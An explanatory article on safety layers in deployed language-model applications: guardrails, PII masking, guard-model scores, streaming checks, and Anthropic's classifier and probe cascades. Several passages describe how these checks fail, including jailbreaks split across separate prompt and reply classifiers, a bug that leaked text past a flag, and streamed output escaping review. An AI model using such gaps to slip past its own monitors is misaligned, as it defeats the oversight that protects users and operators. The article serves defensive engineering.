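# Guardrails, model routers, gateways and observability in deployed language-model applications

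## What happens to a request in a deployed application?

A language-model application is a program, such as a customer-support assistant, that uses a large language model to answer people or act for them. The company that builds and runs the program, the deployer, usually rents the model from another company, the provider, and reaches it through an application programming interface (API). According to TWIML's *ML Platforms for the Generative AI Era*, an overview of the tools companies were using in 2025, much of the operating work has therefore shifted to managing how the application uses models that other companies run.

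Four kinds of component manage a request in a deployed application. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects an input, an output or an action and can block, change or redirect it. A model router selects the model that answers a request. A gateway is the shared service through which an organisation's applications reach models, and it holds the access keys, usage limits and logs. Observability refers to the metrics, logs and traces that let operators work out what a system did and why.

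### The bare model call

An application can run without guardrails, a router, a gateway or observability tools. It puts a fixed block of instructions (the system prompt) before the user's message, sends both to the provider and displays the response. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers usually charge by the token. LinkedIn's first formal generative feature, launched in 2023, came close to this design. GPT-4 wrote articles and members commented on them. Wang (2025) called it a "prompt in, string out" application in *Lessons from Building LinkedIn's GenAI Platform*, although LinkedIn already had a gateway to centralise access to the model.

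A shop could run its customer support by sending each customer's message directly to a language model and returning the reply. The model would have no access to the shop's current refund policy, so it may make up a plausible one. Nothing would screen the customer's message or the reply. If the model provider had an outage, the shop's customer support would stop working too. When a customer complained about a wrong answer, the staff would have no record to help them explain it.

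The software around the model call takes more work to build than the call itself. According to Grab's *Part 1*, a history of agent software at the South-East Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, engineers built the reasoning loop of an internal support bot in an afternoon, then spent two weeks on the login, secret storage, configuration and monitoring around it. That first bot could search documents and logs, but it had no shared record of a request, so engineers had to search the logs of three separate systems to explain a wrong answer. Manning's *Why your AI projects need a platform*, a book chapter, puts the model call at 2% of a production system's complexity. It is hard to know what such a percentage would measure, so Grab's build times are better evidence.

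### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer types into a shop's support assistant: "How long will my refund take, and where can I check on it?"

The message first reaches a gateway, which checks the proof of login sent with it, adds context such as the page the customer was on, and passes the request further into the system. *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 4)* (Flores and Arango, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind at the delivery company DoorDash. Other companies use the word for a service between the application and outside model providers. Grab sends every model call in the company through one such gateway. A single customer question may pass through it several times, since the safety check, the routing step and the answer can each require a model call.

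The input check comes next. It receives the message, and perhaps the recent conversation, and returns a verdict or an altered message. The checker is often a classifier, a model that assigns each item a label from a fixed list. A guard model is a classifier that is itself a language model, trained or prompted to label content as allowed or not allowed. The input check looks mainly for two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model or its guardrails permit what they should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or a file, hoping the model will follow them.

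Yelp (2026) runs two such classifiers in front of the assistant that answers questions on its business pages. One detects unsafe questions. Yelp trained it by fine-tuning a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, on a few thousand labelled examples, about half of them legitimate. The other, trained on roughly 7,000 examples, detects questions outside the assistant's job, such as a request to change a password. To save time, both classifiers run during the first steps of document search. If either rejects the question, the application cancels the search and sends the user a prepared reply. Our refund question passes both kinds of test.

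Retrieval receives the cleared question and returns documents that may contain the answer. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a separate customer-service chatbot that searches about 370 help articles. Software converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of article titles, summaries and headings. It discards weak matches and keeps at most five whole articles. This search had a recall of about 94% on Yelp's own test set, so if each test question has one right article, the search misses it about 6% of the time. The chosen articles go into the prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them.

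Retrieval also gives hostile text a second way to reach the model. An input check that examines only the customer's message misses hostile text in the retrieved documents, so Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* puts retrieved text within the scope of input guardrails. The risk depends on who writes the documents. Yelp's support bot retrieves the company's own help articles, but its business-page assistant retrieves reviews written by the public, and a classifier that labels only the user's question does not detect hostile text planted in a review.

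The choice of model can come before or after retrieval. A router takes the question and returns the name of a model or of a whole procedure. Yelp's support bot starts by choosing a procedure, using a language model to assign each message to one of five workflows. A general question like ours goes to retrieval and generation. A refund request leads to a guided form. Messages about cancellation or reviews get fixed text, because Yelp judges the financial and legal risk too high for a generated answer. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, has matched models to features in advance instead of choosing for each message. It uses Google's Gemini for its document editor and Anthropic's Claude to plan longer research tasks.

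During generation, the model receives the assembled prompt and produces a draft reply one token at a time. The application may hold the draft until it is complete or stream it, showing each piece of text as it arrives.

The output check receives the draft answer, often with the retrieved documents, and releases, alters or blocks the draft. Yelp's support bot checks each answer for safety and length, then keeps a link only if it appears in one of the retrieved articles, because the model frequently invented web addresses. That comparison may matter more than any safety classifier to a customer asking where to check on a refund.

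Streaming makes output checks less effective, because a check that needs the whole reply cannot finish until the user has already read most of it. In the talk *Productionizing LLM Gateways*, Manuja (2026), an engineer at the communications company Twilio, stressed that a gateway cannot take back text it has sent. For structured outputs (replies in a fixed data format), Manuja advised giving up streaming and running the guardrails concurrently.

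The approved reply returns to the customer through the gateway. Along the way, the application logs the message, the verdicts, the documents, the full prompt, the model's name, the draft and the time each stage took. A trace links these entries into a record of one request's path, and each timed step within it is a span. Yelp grades a sample of the logged answers from its business-page assistant, so it finds some errors only after a customer has read them.

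### Where the roles overlap

In working systems, the four components share software. A gateway is a convenient place to run guardrails because the traffic already passes through it. Databricks, a data-platform vendor, sells a gateway that lets customers turn on redaction of personal data and screening for jailbreaks. A gateway can also handle routing. Grab gave its developers a single interface to several providers, where they can switch models by changing one parameter. Grab found that this also made it easy to set up rules for switching models automatically.

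Guardrails can also route requests. Yelp's scope classifier, for example, sends a person who asks for good plumbers to the search page. A guardrail can also pass a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model instead of refusing it, which is called fallback. In failover, a gateway switches to another model or provider because the first is unavailable or over its limit. Engineers often call both "fallback", but the difference matters for safety because fallback depends on a judgement about a request's content, while failover can happen to any request.

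Because the names overlap so much, a check's position on the request path is a better guide to what it can do than its name. LiteLLM, a gateway vendor, learned this from an internal agent, a program in which a model repeatedly calls tools until it has finished a task. A guardrail attached to each model call could not distinguish a user's question from the agent's own intermediate steps, and running it on every tool call added about five minutes to a session. LiteLLM concluded that guardrails belong at the boundary where requests enter the agent and results leave it. That placement works for checking conversation, but another control has to check the agent's actions in between.

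### What the provider controls and what the deployer controls

Safeguards on the same request belong to two different companies, and neither has a full view of the other's.

| Safeguard | Run by | What the other party can see | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Provider | The deployer sees only the replies | Provider; the deployer can adjust the system prompt or choose another model |
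| Provider's filters on prompts and replies | Provider | The deployer sees a refusal, a cut-off reply or an error | Provider; some offer customers a few settings |
| Input and output guardrails in the application | Deployer | The provider sees only the prompts that pass | Deployer |
| Permissions and rules in tool code | Deployer | The provider sees the tool descriptions and results placed in the prompt | Deployer |

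The provider can compare attacks across many customers, but it cannot know a particular shop's refund policy or whether a particular person may see an order, so the deployer is responsible for those rules. Atlassian, for example, uses small open models from Meta to check requests against its own acceptable-use policy, whichever provider's model will answer. OpenAI's guide for builders divides the work in the same way, with the application running its own checks before and after the model and keeping its own traces.

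Deployers also limit what providers learn, usually for privacy. Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026) describes a proxy that replaces each employee's identity with a random identifier, adds the provider's key on the server so that no laptop holds it, and marks requests so that the provider does not store them. Atlassian reports that its outside providers retain neither inputs nor outputs. A provider that keeps nothing can still filter requests as it processes them, but it cannot review them later, so the deployer's log may be the only evidence of what happened.

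The division disappears when a company hosts an open model itself. Over one month, Cloudflare served nearly 9% of its internal requests from its own platform, so no outside company received or filtered those prompts.

### From a gateway to a company platform

By mid-2024, engineers had a common view of how these applications grow. A team starts with a direct call to the model, then adds retrieval, guardrails, and a router and gateway, in that order. Next it caches earlier answers to save time and money, and finally it adds tools that let the model change things in the world. The team builds observability into every part of the system.

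Uber's *Navigating the LLM Landscape* (2024) describes the company's gateway as of that July, when it served nearly 30 teams and 16 million queries a month. The gateway kept audit logs and had one built-in guardrail, a redactor that replaced names and phone numbers with placeholders before a prompt left the company and restored them in the reply. The redactor could add several seconds to a long request, until a faster model cut the delay by more than 80%. It also made some answers worse, because the outside model received a question such as "Who is George Washington?" with a placeholder instead of the name. A cache could no longer distinguish that question from the same one about Abraham Lincoln. Uber listed broader safety guardrails as future work. By 2026, according to a session listing from the RSA Conference, a security-industry event, Uber had built a central platform called AI Guard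 that intercepts model traffic to catch jailbreaks, prompt injection, unsafe content and policy breaches.

The newer platforms are organised around agents. Ask DoorDash, which has handled more than two million conversations, passes each request from the gateway to an orchestrator, which picks a specialised agent for restaurants, groceries or reservations. Follow-up messages go straight to the same agent until the subject changes. The agents act through a shared library of more than 60 tools. Flores and Arango distinguish prompt instructions, which only guide the model's choice of tool, from ordinary code, which validates every call and enforces permissions before anything reaches DoorDash's services. In a refund assistant, such code could block any payout larger than the order's value, even if the model ignored an instruction not to issue one.

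Sharing a framework also moves some decisions from application developers to a central team. At Grab, more than 500 services run on a common framework, and the central team can change which provider serves a model without any application changing its code. This helps during an outage, but an application's developers may not have tested their prompts and checks with the new provider. DoorDash requires every change to shared code to pass common quality tests, because one defect can affect several agents. Manuja doubts that a whole company should depend on one gateway, and recommends setting the rules centrally but running separate gateways, so that a single failure does not stop every application.

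## What do guardrails check, and how?

Guardrails use methods that range from comparing spellings to prompting a second language model for a judgement. Most applications need several, because each method misses errors that another can catch.

### Patterns and word lists

The simplest guardrail compares text with a list of words and phrases to block. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets deployers enter such a list in Bedrock Guardrails, a set of configurable checks it sells. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, this filter looks for exact matches in prompts and replies. Another filter, described in *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot-building product, ignores capitals and punctuation but does not match parts of words, so an entry for "crypto" matches "CRYPTO!" but not "cryptocurrency".

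A regular expression matches a pattern of characters instead of a fixed word. The pattern for a British National Insurance number, for example, is two letters, six digits and a final letter. For card numbers, engineers often add a checksum, a calculation that the digits of a genuine number must satisfy, so that the guardrail does not flag every long number.

These checks return a match or no match, usually with the match's position. They are fast and their mistakes are easy to explain, but they ignore meaning. A shop's filter that blocks the word "bomb" rejects a customer's request for bath bombs and misses a request for explosives that avoids the word. A checksum can also cause a miss, because a card number with one mistyped digit fails the test and the filter lets it through with all the other digits intact.

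### Detectors of personal data

Names and addresses have no fixed shape, so detecting them requires a trained model. OpenAI (2026) released one in April called Privacy Filter, which is small enough to run on a laptop. It gives every token one of 33 labels: one for ordinary text, and four for each of eight kinds of private data, such as people, phone numbers and passwords. The four labels show whether a token begins, continues or ends an item, or is the whole item. A decoding step then picks the most probable consistent sequence of labels, which gives the position and type of each item. A deployer can adjust the decoder to mark more or less text, but has to retrain the model to change the categories.

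The detector depends heavily on nearby words. In OpenAI's test on artificial sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase like "this is my home landline number" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came afterwards, and 32% when the number stood alone. This matters for a support assistant because customers often reply with only digits when asked for a phone number. Giving the detector the preceding question as well can reduce the problem.

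### Masking a phone number and restoring it

Suppose a customer writes: "My phone number is 07700 900123. Can you text me when the refund arrives?" Deleting the number protects it, but the model may then be unable to write a useful reply. Reversible masking, which Uber's early gateway used, hides the number from the model and puts it back afterwards.

1. The detector marks "07700 900123" as a phone number.
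2. The software replaces it with the placeholder {PHONE_1} and stores the pair in a lookup table that stays with the deployer.
3. The model receives the message with the placeholder and answers: "We will text {PHONE_1} when your refund arrives."
4. The software finds {PHONE_1} in the answer, looks it up and restores the number before the customer sees the reply.

The numbering is necessary. If the placeholder gave only the type, the software could not restore a message that contained two phone numbers.

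If the detector misses the number in step 1, the software sends it to the outside model, and nothing in the reply reveals the mistake. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) measured such leaks on 1,000 synthetic documents in each of two languages, including contracts, letters and medical summaries. The best existing tools left at least one whole value visible in 58% of the UK English documents and 61% of the Russian ones. Length explains much of this. The English documents held about 26 private values each, and a detector that missed just 3% of values, independently of one another, would expose at least one in about 55% of documents that long. Beskorovainyi's own tool left a whole value visible in fewer than 0.5% of documents, but it was developed using documents from the same generator, so real ones may be harder.

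Detectors also miss what their builders did not think to look for. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a government help desk that used patterns and a dictionary of 417 technicians' usernames to mask its old support tickets before an assistant could search them. One pass made 64,701 replacements, and a check for the target patterns found none remaining. In a later test, the assistant still reproduced a technician's full name, because the dictionary did not cover names written out in e-mail headers and signatures. The masking did improve answers, unlike Uber's, which had made some worse, because the model wrote general templates instead of copying an earlier person's details.

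The model can also damage a placeholder by dropping the brackets, rewording the label or inventing a {PHONE_2} that has no entry in the table. The software in *PromptGraph* (2026) restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry and passes further checks. Otherwise, the customer in our example might read "We will text PHONE 1", which is unhelpful but doesn't disclose a number. A more tolerant program also repairs near matches, as Beskorovainyi's did when models had dropped the brackets. This restores more values, but it could put one person's number where another's belongs. Names are harder to restore in Russian because surnames change their endings. Beskorovainyi's tool restored at least 99% of all placeholders in English, but only 94.6% of the name placeholders in Russian.

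*Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) uses realistic false values instead of placeholder labels. For example, it shifts a date by a secret number of days and reverses the shift on the user's device. If the model adds two weeks to the false date, the restored date is still two weeks after the real one. The drawback is that an unrestored false value looks genuine, whereas a customer can recognize a leftover placeholder as an error.

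Masking protects personal data only where it is applied. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* warns that if the deployer has turned on Bedrock's log of model calls, the log keeps the original, unmasked request. The filter also skips the data that a model exchanges with tools.

### Classifiers trained on examples

Harmful and off-topic requests can be worded in any way, so a check for them has to assess the message as a whole. To build a conventional classifier, people label thousands of messages as acceptable or unacceptable, then train a model to predict the labels. The classifier gives each new message a score for each label, and the guardrail acts when a score passes a threshold that the deployer sets.

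A classifier trained on labelled examples is not given the written policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, it infers the policy from similarities among the examples that people labelled unsafe. Changing the policy therefore requires labelling more examples and retraining the classifier. Yelp's two classifiers work this way, so they may miss a new kind of off-topic question until Yelp trains them on examples of it.

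Small classifiers are quick. Knowledgator reports that its *opir multitask large v1.0* takes about 26 milliseconds to score 1,024 tokens of English for jailbreaks, prompt injection and toxic language. The model was trained on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, so a deployer has to split longer documents, and an attack spread over two pieces may look harmless in each.

### How a guard model produces a score

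A guard model receives the policy along with the content. Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta, starts its answer with the word "safe" or "unsafe". It chooses that word by calculating a probability for every possible first token, and software can convert these probabilities into a score.

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, give the calculation. Let *p* be the probability of the word that the model chose:

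- if the word is "unsafe", the score is *p*;
- if the word is "safe", the score is 1 − *p*.

Model software usually reports the logarithm of a probability, which must first be converted back to a probability. If the model answers "safe" with a log-probability of −0.36, then *p* = e^(−0.36), or about 0.70, and the score is 1 − *p*, or about 0.30. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 lets the message through, but one with a threshold of 0.25 flags it, even though the model answered "safe".

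*Shieldstral* (2026), a technical report on an open guard model from the French company Mistral, uses a variant. The deployer writes the policy as a question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the model answers with a single token. The score compares only the two permitted answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "no" has 0.40, the score is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. This calculation ignores the other 0.15, which is spread over irrelevant words. The Llama Guard calculation includes that 0.15 in the "unsafe" score whenever the model answers "safe".

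Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* works through a borderline request on an educational platform for children: "Tell me a scary story about monsters that eat people." The model gives it a score of 0.531, so thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 flag the request and a threshold of 0.7 lets it pass. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones (false positives), while a higher threshold misses more harmful items (false negatives). The score shows how far the model favours "yes" over "no", not the probability that the story is unsuitable. A deployer has to test labelled examples from its own traffic to find out how often a given score is right.

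The wording of the question also determines what a guard model can catch. Mistral trained Shieldstral on pairs of examples that use the same harmful text but ask about neighbouring categories, so the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. In a test built on the same principle, a text about a kidnapping should get "no" when the question is about deliberate physical harm. This precision lets a deployer enforce one rule without enforcing others, but harms that no rule covers can get through. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents another guard model of this type, acknowledges that the model may label a risk "safe" if the current policy does not cover it.

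A written policy does not make up for gaps in a guardrail model's knowledge of a language. In a test by Chu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of 133 unsafe prompts from Taiwan. Most of the missed prompts used a local style of internet slang that presents a hostile remark as a casual question. Further training on Taiwanese examples raised the share of unsafe prompts it caught from 56% to 94%.

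### What policies a deployer can write

Current products differ in how much the deployer can customize them. Bedrock Guardrails works mostly through settings. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes harm categories with adjustable filter strength, word lists, and "denied topics" defined in ordinary language. According to AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the deployer can define up to 30 topics but can't define one by exception, such as "all contents except medical information". A shop could use this feature to deny investment advice, but not to deny everything except questions about orders.

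NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, released in June 2026, checks text and images in 12 languages. According to OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), it labels the prompt and the response as safe or unsafe, names the harm category and can include its reasoning. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* (2026), which documents an earlier model, also suggests training that model to keep a customer-service bot on topic.

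Shieldstral accepts any policy that can be phrased as a yes/no question, together with an instruction on context and strictness. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* recommends a separate query for each policy. In one of its examples, an insult ending in "you're going to get what's coming to you" scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech, so the deployer can respond to each separately. Mistral warns that the model is less reliable on encoded text and very long documents.

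gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that reasons through the rules before it gives a label, takes the longest policies. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and a few examples close to the line. The model can handle about 10,000 tokens of policy, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 works better, and each additional policy in the same prompt slightly reduced accuracy. The guide advises against words such as "usually" because they leave the exceptions undefined.

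The deployer can ask this model for a bare 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a short explanation, which helps a reviewer find a badly written rule. A field such as "confidence: high" in the output is text the model has written, not a probability like Shieldstral's score. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the model, which also needs far more computing. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise with a guard model that can either give a quick verdict on a custom policy or write an explanation first.

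Some rules are better written as code. A refund policy might rule out refunds after 30 days unless the item is faulty, but still refuse one if the customer caused the fault. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on rules with nested exceptions like these. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 judged 61 of 68 cases in one set correctly and got the other seven wrong in all ten repeat runs. By April most of those errors had gone, although the model's name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells a rule engine, and they did not test dedicated guard models. Still, a deployer who had tested a policy in March would not have known that the model's behaviour had changed. Code that compares dates and fault codes gives the same answer every time, provided someone has entered the facts correctly.

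### Format checks and constrained generation

When another program will use a reply, the reply needs a fixed format, often JSON, a notation for named fields and their values. A validator checks the reply against a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each may hold, and returns either the data or an error. A schema for refunds might require an eight-digit order number and an amount greater than zero. Yelp's check of links against the retrieved articles is similar, but the list of permitted values changes with the articles retrieved.

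Constrained generation prevents format errors while the model is writing. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid reply and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the next character must be a digit, for example, the model cannot write "about forty pounds". A reply can still be invalid if it reaches its length limit before it is complete.

Neither method checks whether the contents are true. A £400 refund on a £40 order fits the schema, and only code that looks up the order can reject it. A strict format may also hide uncertainty. If a field accepts only "approved" or "rejected", the output cannot show that there was too little information to decide, so the schema needs a third option for that case.

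### Checks of an answer against its sources

A grounding check compares a reply with the documents that the application retrieved. Bedrock's version receives the documents, the user's question and the reply, and returns two scores. The grounding score measures whether the documents support the reply, and the relevance score measures whether the reply answers the question. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan, and the user asks for Japan's capital. The reply "The capital of Japan is London" gets a low grounding score. The reply "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but gets a low relevance score.

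Higher scores are better in this check, so the guardrail blocks a reply if either score falls below its threshold. With both thresholds at 0.7, it blocks a reply that scores 0.9 for grounding and 0.6 for relevance. The method can catch errors that a word comparison would miss, such as a number that appears in the source but is given the wrong meaning in the reply. In another AWS example, a bank's document gives 23.99% as the charge for paying a credit card bill late, but the reply presents it as the card's transaction charge.

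The check cannot detect errors in the source itself. If the shop's help page still describes last year's refund policy, an answer faithful to that page is wrong but gets a high score. Designers also choose how strict to make the check. Bedrock's older version marks down reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, while the newer one tolerates them, so AWS tells deployers to retest their thresholds when they switch.

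By default, Bedrock exempts text marked as a grounding source from all its other checks, including the one for prompt attacks, unless the deployer adds a second mark. A team that adds grounding checks to reduce false answers could therefore fail to check a retrieved customer review for hostile instructions.

### What happens after a flag

Bedrock's personal-data filter can block a message, mask part of it, or only report what it found. Applications can also retry or pass the case to a person or another system.

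| Response | What the software does | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Withholds the message or reply and shows a prepared text | A false positive leaves a genuine customer without an answer; an attacker learns which wording failed |
| Mask | Hides the flagged part and continues | The model may lose information it needs |
| Retry | Asks the model for another reply | A second wait and a second charge; repeated attempts may end with a bad reply that the check cannot detect |
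| Ask a person | Holds the case for a reviewer | Staff time and delay; the reviewer may see private information |
| Change model | Sends the request to a fallback model | The answer may be worse, and the other model has different safeguards |
| Report only | Records the flag and lets the text through | No protection at the time |

The best response depends on the type of error. Retrying works well for broken JSON, because a second attempt often succeeds and the validator can confirm that it did, but it works poorly for a harmful request, which is the same each time. Masking works when the harmful part has a clear start and end, as a phone number does. Human review is too slow for most chat messages, but it makes sense for a large refund or a case that the policy does not settle. OpenAI's guide recommends that the policy include a route to manual review for ambiguous cases, and its sample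 spam policy automatically escalates only the most serious category, which includes phishing and malware. Report-only mode is useful before a launch because it lets a deployer count how many genuine customers a new check would have blocked.

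## How can every message be checked quickly and cheaply?

Guardrails can delay a reply at two points. An input check delays the first word if the application waits for the check before calling the model. An output check that needs the whole reply causes a longer delay, because the application cannot show anything until the model has finished writing. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, a help page updated in August 2026, gives a typical delay of about 500 milliseconds per request for its gateway's guardrails.

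An application can hide much of the delay from an input check by running the model at the same time and withholding its response until the check finishes. If the check rejects the message, the deployer still pays for the discarded tokens. This does not work for an output check, which needs the model's response before it can start.

### What the user may already have read

Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second and a reply is 400 tokens long. If the application checks the whole reply before showing it, the customer waits four seconds plus the time of the check. If it checks and releases 200 tokens at a time, the first text appears after a little over two seconds. Checking every 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, cuts the wait to a fraction of a second but requires more than 30 checks.

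| When the check runs | What the user may have read before a block | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| On the whole reply, before display | Nothing | The whole generation time plus one check |
| On each buffered chunk, before release | Earlier chunks, all of which passed | The time to fill and check one chunk |
| On each batch of tokens, while the text streams | The harmful passage and whatever followed it while the check ran | None |
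| On the whole reply, after display | Everything | None |

Vendors have chosen different defaults for when to check a reply. F5, a security company, scans the full reply before sending any of it to the user. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, Bedrock buffers and scans each chunk before releasing it, unless the deployer selects an asynchronous mode that sends text immediately and blocks only what comes after a detection. Bedrock can't mask personal data in that mode. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters for Bedrock's agents. NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit checks 200 tokens at a time and carries over 50 from the previous chunk for context. By default, it sends each chunk to the user before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*.

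According to *Content filtering*, a 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service, the asynchronous filter limits how much unfiltered text a user can see. The signal to stop arrives within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, of the offending text. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the application streams them word by word until it receives a stop notice covering 991 characters.

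Developers may expose users to unchecked text without meaning to. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, advises developers whose Azure replies arrive slowly and in big chunks to switch to the asynchronous filter. The chunks appear because text is buffered for checking, so the switch improves the display by removing the check before release. On Cloudflare's gateway, whether a streamed reply is checked before delivery depends on which address the application calls. One address turns the reply into a single checked block. The other logs the verdict but delivers the whole reply regardless.

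### Judging an unfinished reply

A check that runs during generation has to judge text before it is complete, a limitation that *FreoStream* (2026) aims to reduce. For example, "Mixing this cleaner with bleach produces" could begin a safety warning or harmful instructions. Stopping the reply there will cut off many warnings, but waiting for more text may let harmful instructions through.

*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops a reply only after judging *k* tokens harmful. Deployers can set *k*, and a higher value, like a higher threshold, means fewer false alarms but more misses. *SentGuard* (2026) instead checks each completed sentence while the model keeps writing, and releases only those that pass. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. A shop with that error rate would interrupt about one good reply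 in 13, which few could tolerate, although ordinary traffic may be easier to judge than a benchmark.

Training data causes a further difficulty because people usually label a whole reply as harmful. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADTGuard* that such a label does not show where the harm begins. Their system gradually refines its own labels for each token during training, then checks each token before it is released.

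### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with these problems for its own models. Anthropic started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not discuss. A language model wrote harmful and harmless examples from the rules, and Anthropic used them to train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. After every token, the reply classifier estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the estimate passes a threshold. The main test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

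The prototype resisted attack well but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, the system refused 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version, compared with 14% without it.

During the prototype's trial, one tester seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that delivered up to 128 more tokens, or about 100 words, after the classifier flagged the reply. Measuring only the classifier's accuracy would not have revealed the error.

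Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could also exploit the separation between the two classifiers. An attacker could scatter a forbidden request through a long, harmless-looking prompt, then have the model disguise its answer from a classifier that had not received the prompt. Two attacks of this kind also made the model less accurate, cutting Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

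Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes them, using the whole conversation as context. This made it harder for attackers to find disguises that worked, but it cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers because it used a larger model on the replies.

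### What a two-stage cascade costs

Anthropic next reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a large classifier. The small classifier can't refuse anything by itself, so it can raise many false alarms without any user noticing. Some routers also use a cascade to choose which model answers.

The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the large one. If the small classifier costs 1 per exchange and the large one costs 3, the average cost is:

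1 × 100% + 3 × 10% = 1.3

If running the small classifier on every message costs 1 unit, running the large classifier on every message would cost 3. Screening everything with the small classifier and escalating some messages to the large one costs 1.3, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Halving the number of escalations would therefore save only about 12%, while halving the cost of the small classifier would save 38%. To save much more, Anthropic needed a cheaper way to screen every message.

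### Probes that reuse the model's own calculations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, from which the model goes on to predict the next token. A linear probe takes these existing numbers and calculates a weighted sum:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ)

Here ψₜ is a single list of the activations at token *t* from all the layers. W is a list of weights and b is a constant, both learned in training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a probability of harm.

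A single odd token can produce a high score, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +12. The +12 token alone would give a probability of almost 1, but the average score is −3, which gives about 0.05, so the reply continues. If all 16 tokens scored +2, the probability would be 0.88. In practice, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing one number instead of 16.

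Each training label also covered a whole exchange. If two replies shared a harmless opening and only one later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout that opening, because half the examples are labelled "harmful". Anthropic instead weighted each position's error in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ), so a position that scores +2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

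Probes take very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. On a stored set of about 7,000 attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

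*PGuard* (2026) presents a similar check for models that handle images as well as text. The same computation that predicts the next token also produces a risk score for the text so far, and the system can pass flagged content to a slower guardrail that reasons about it. Both designs need access to the model's activations, which providers and companies that host open models have. A deployer that uses a model through an ordinary API receives only text and perhaps some token probabilities.

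### How well the combined system worked

Anthropic's final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, it takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 0.55 of the weight on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. The combination performed better than either one alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

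Testers attacked four designs in turn, for rewards of up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
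|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

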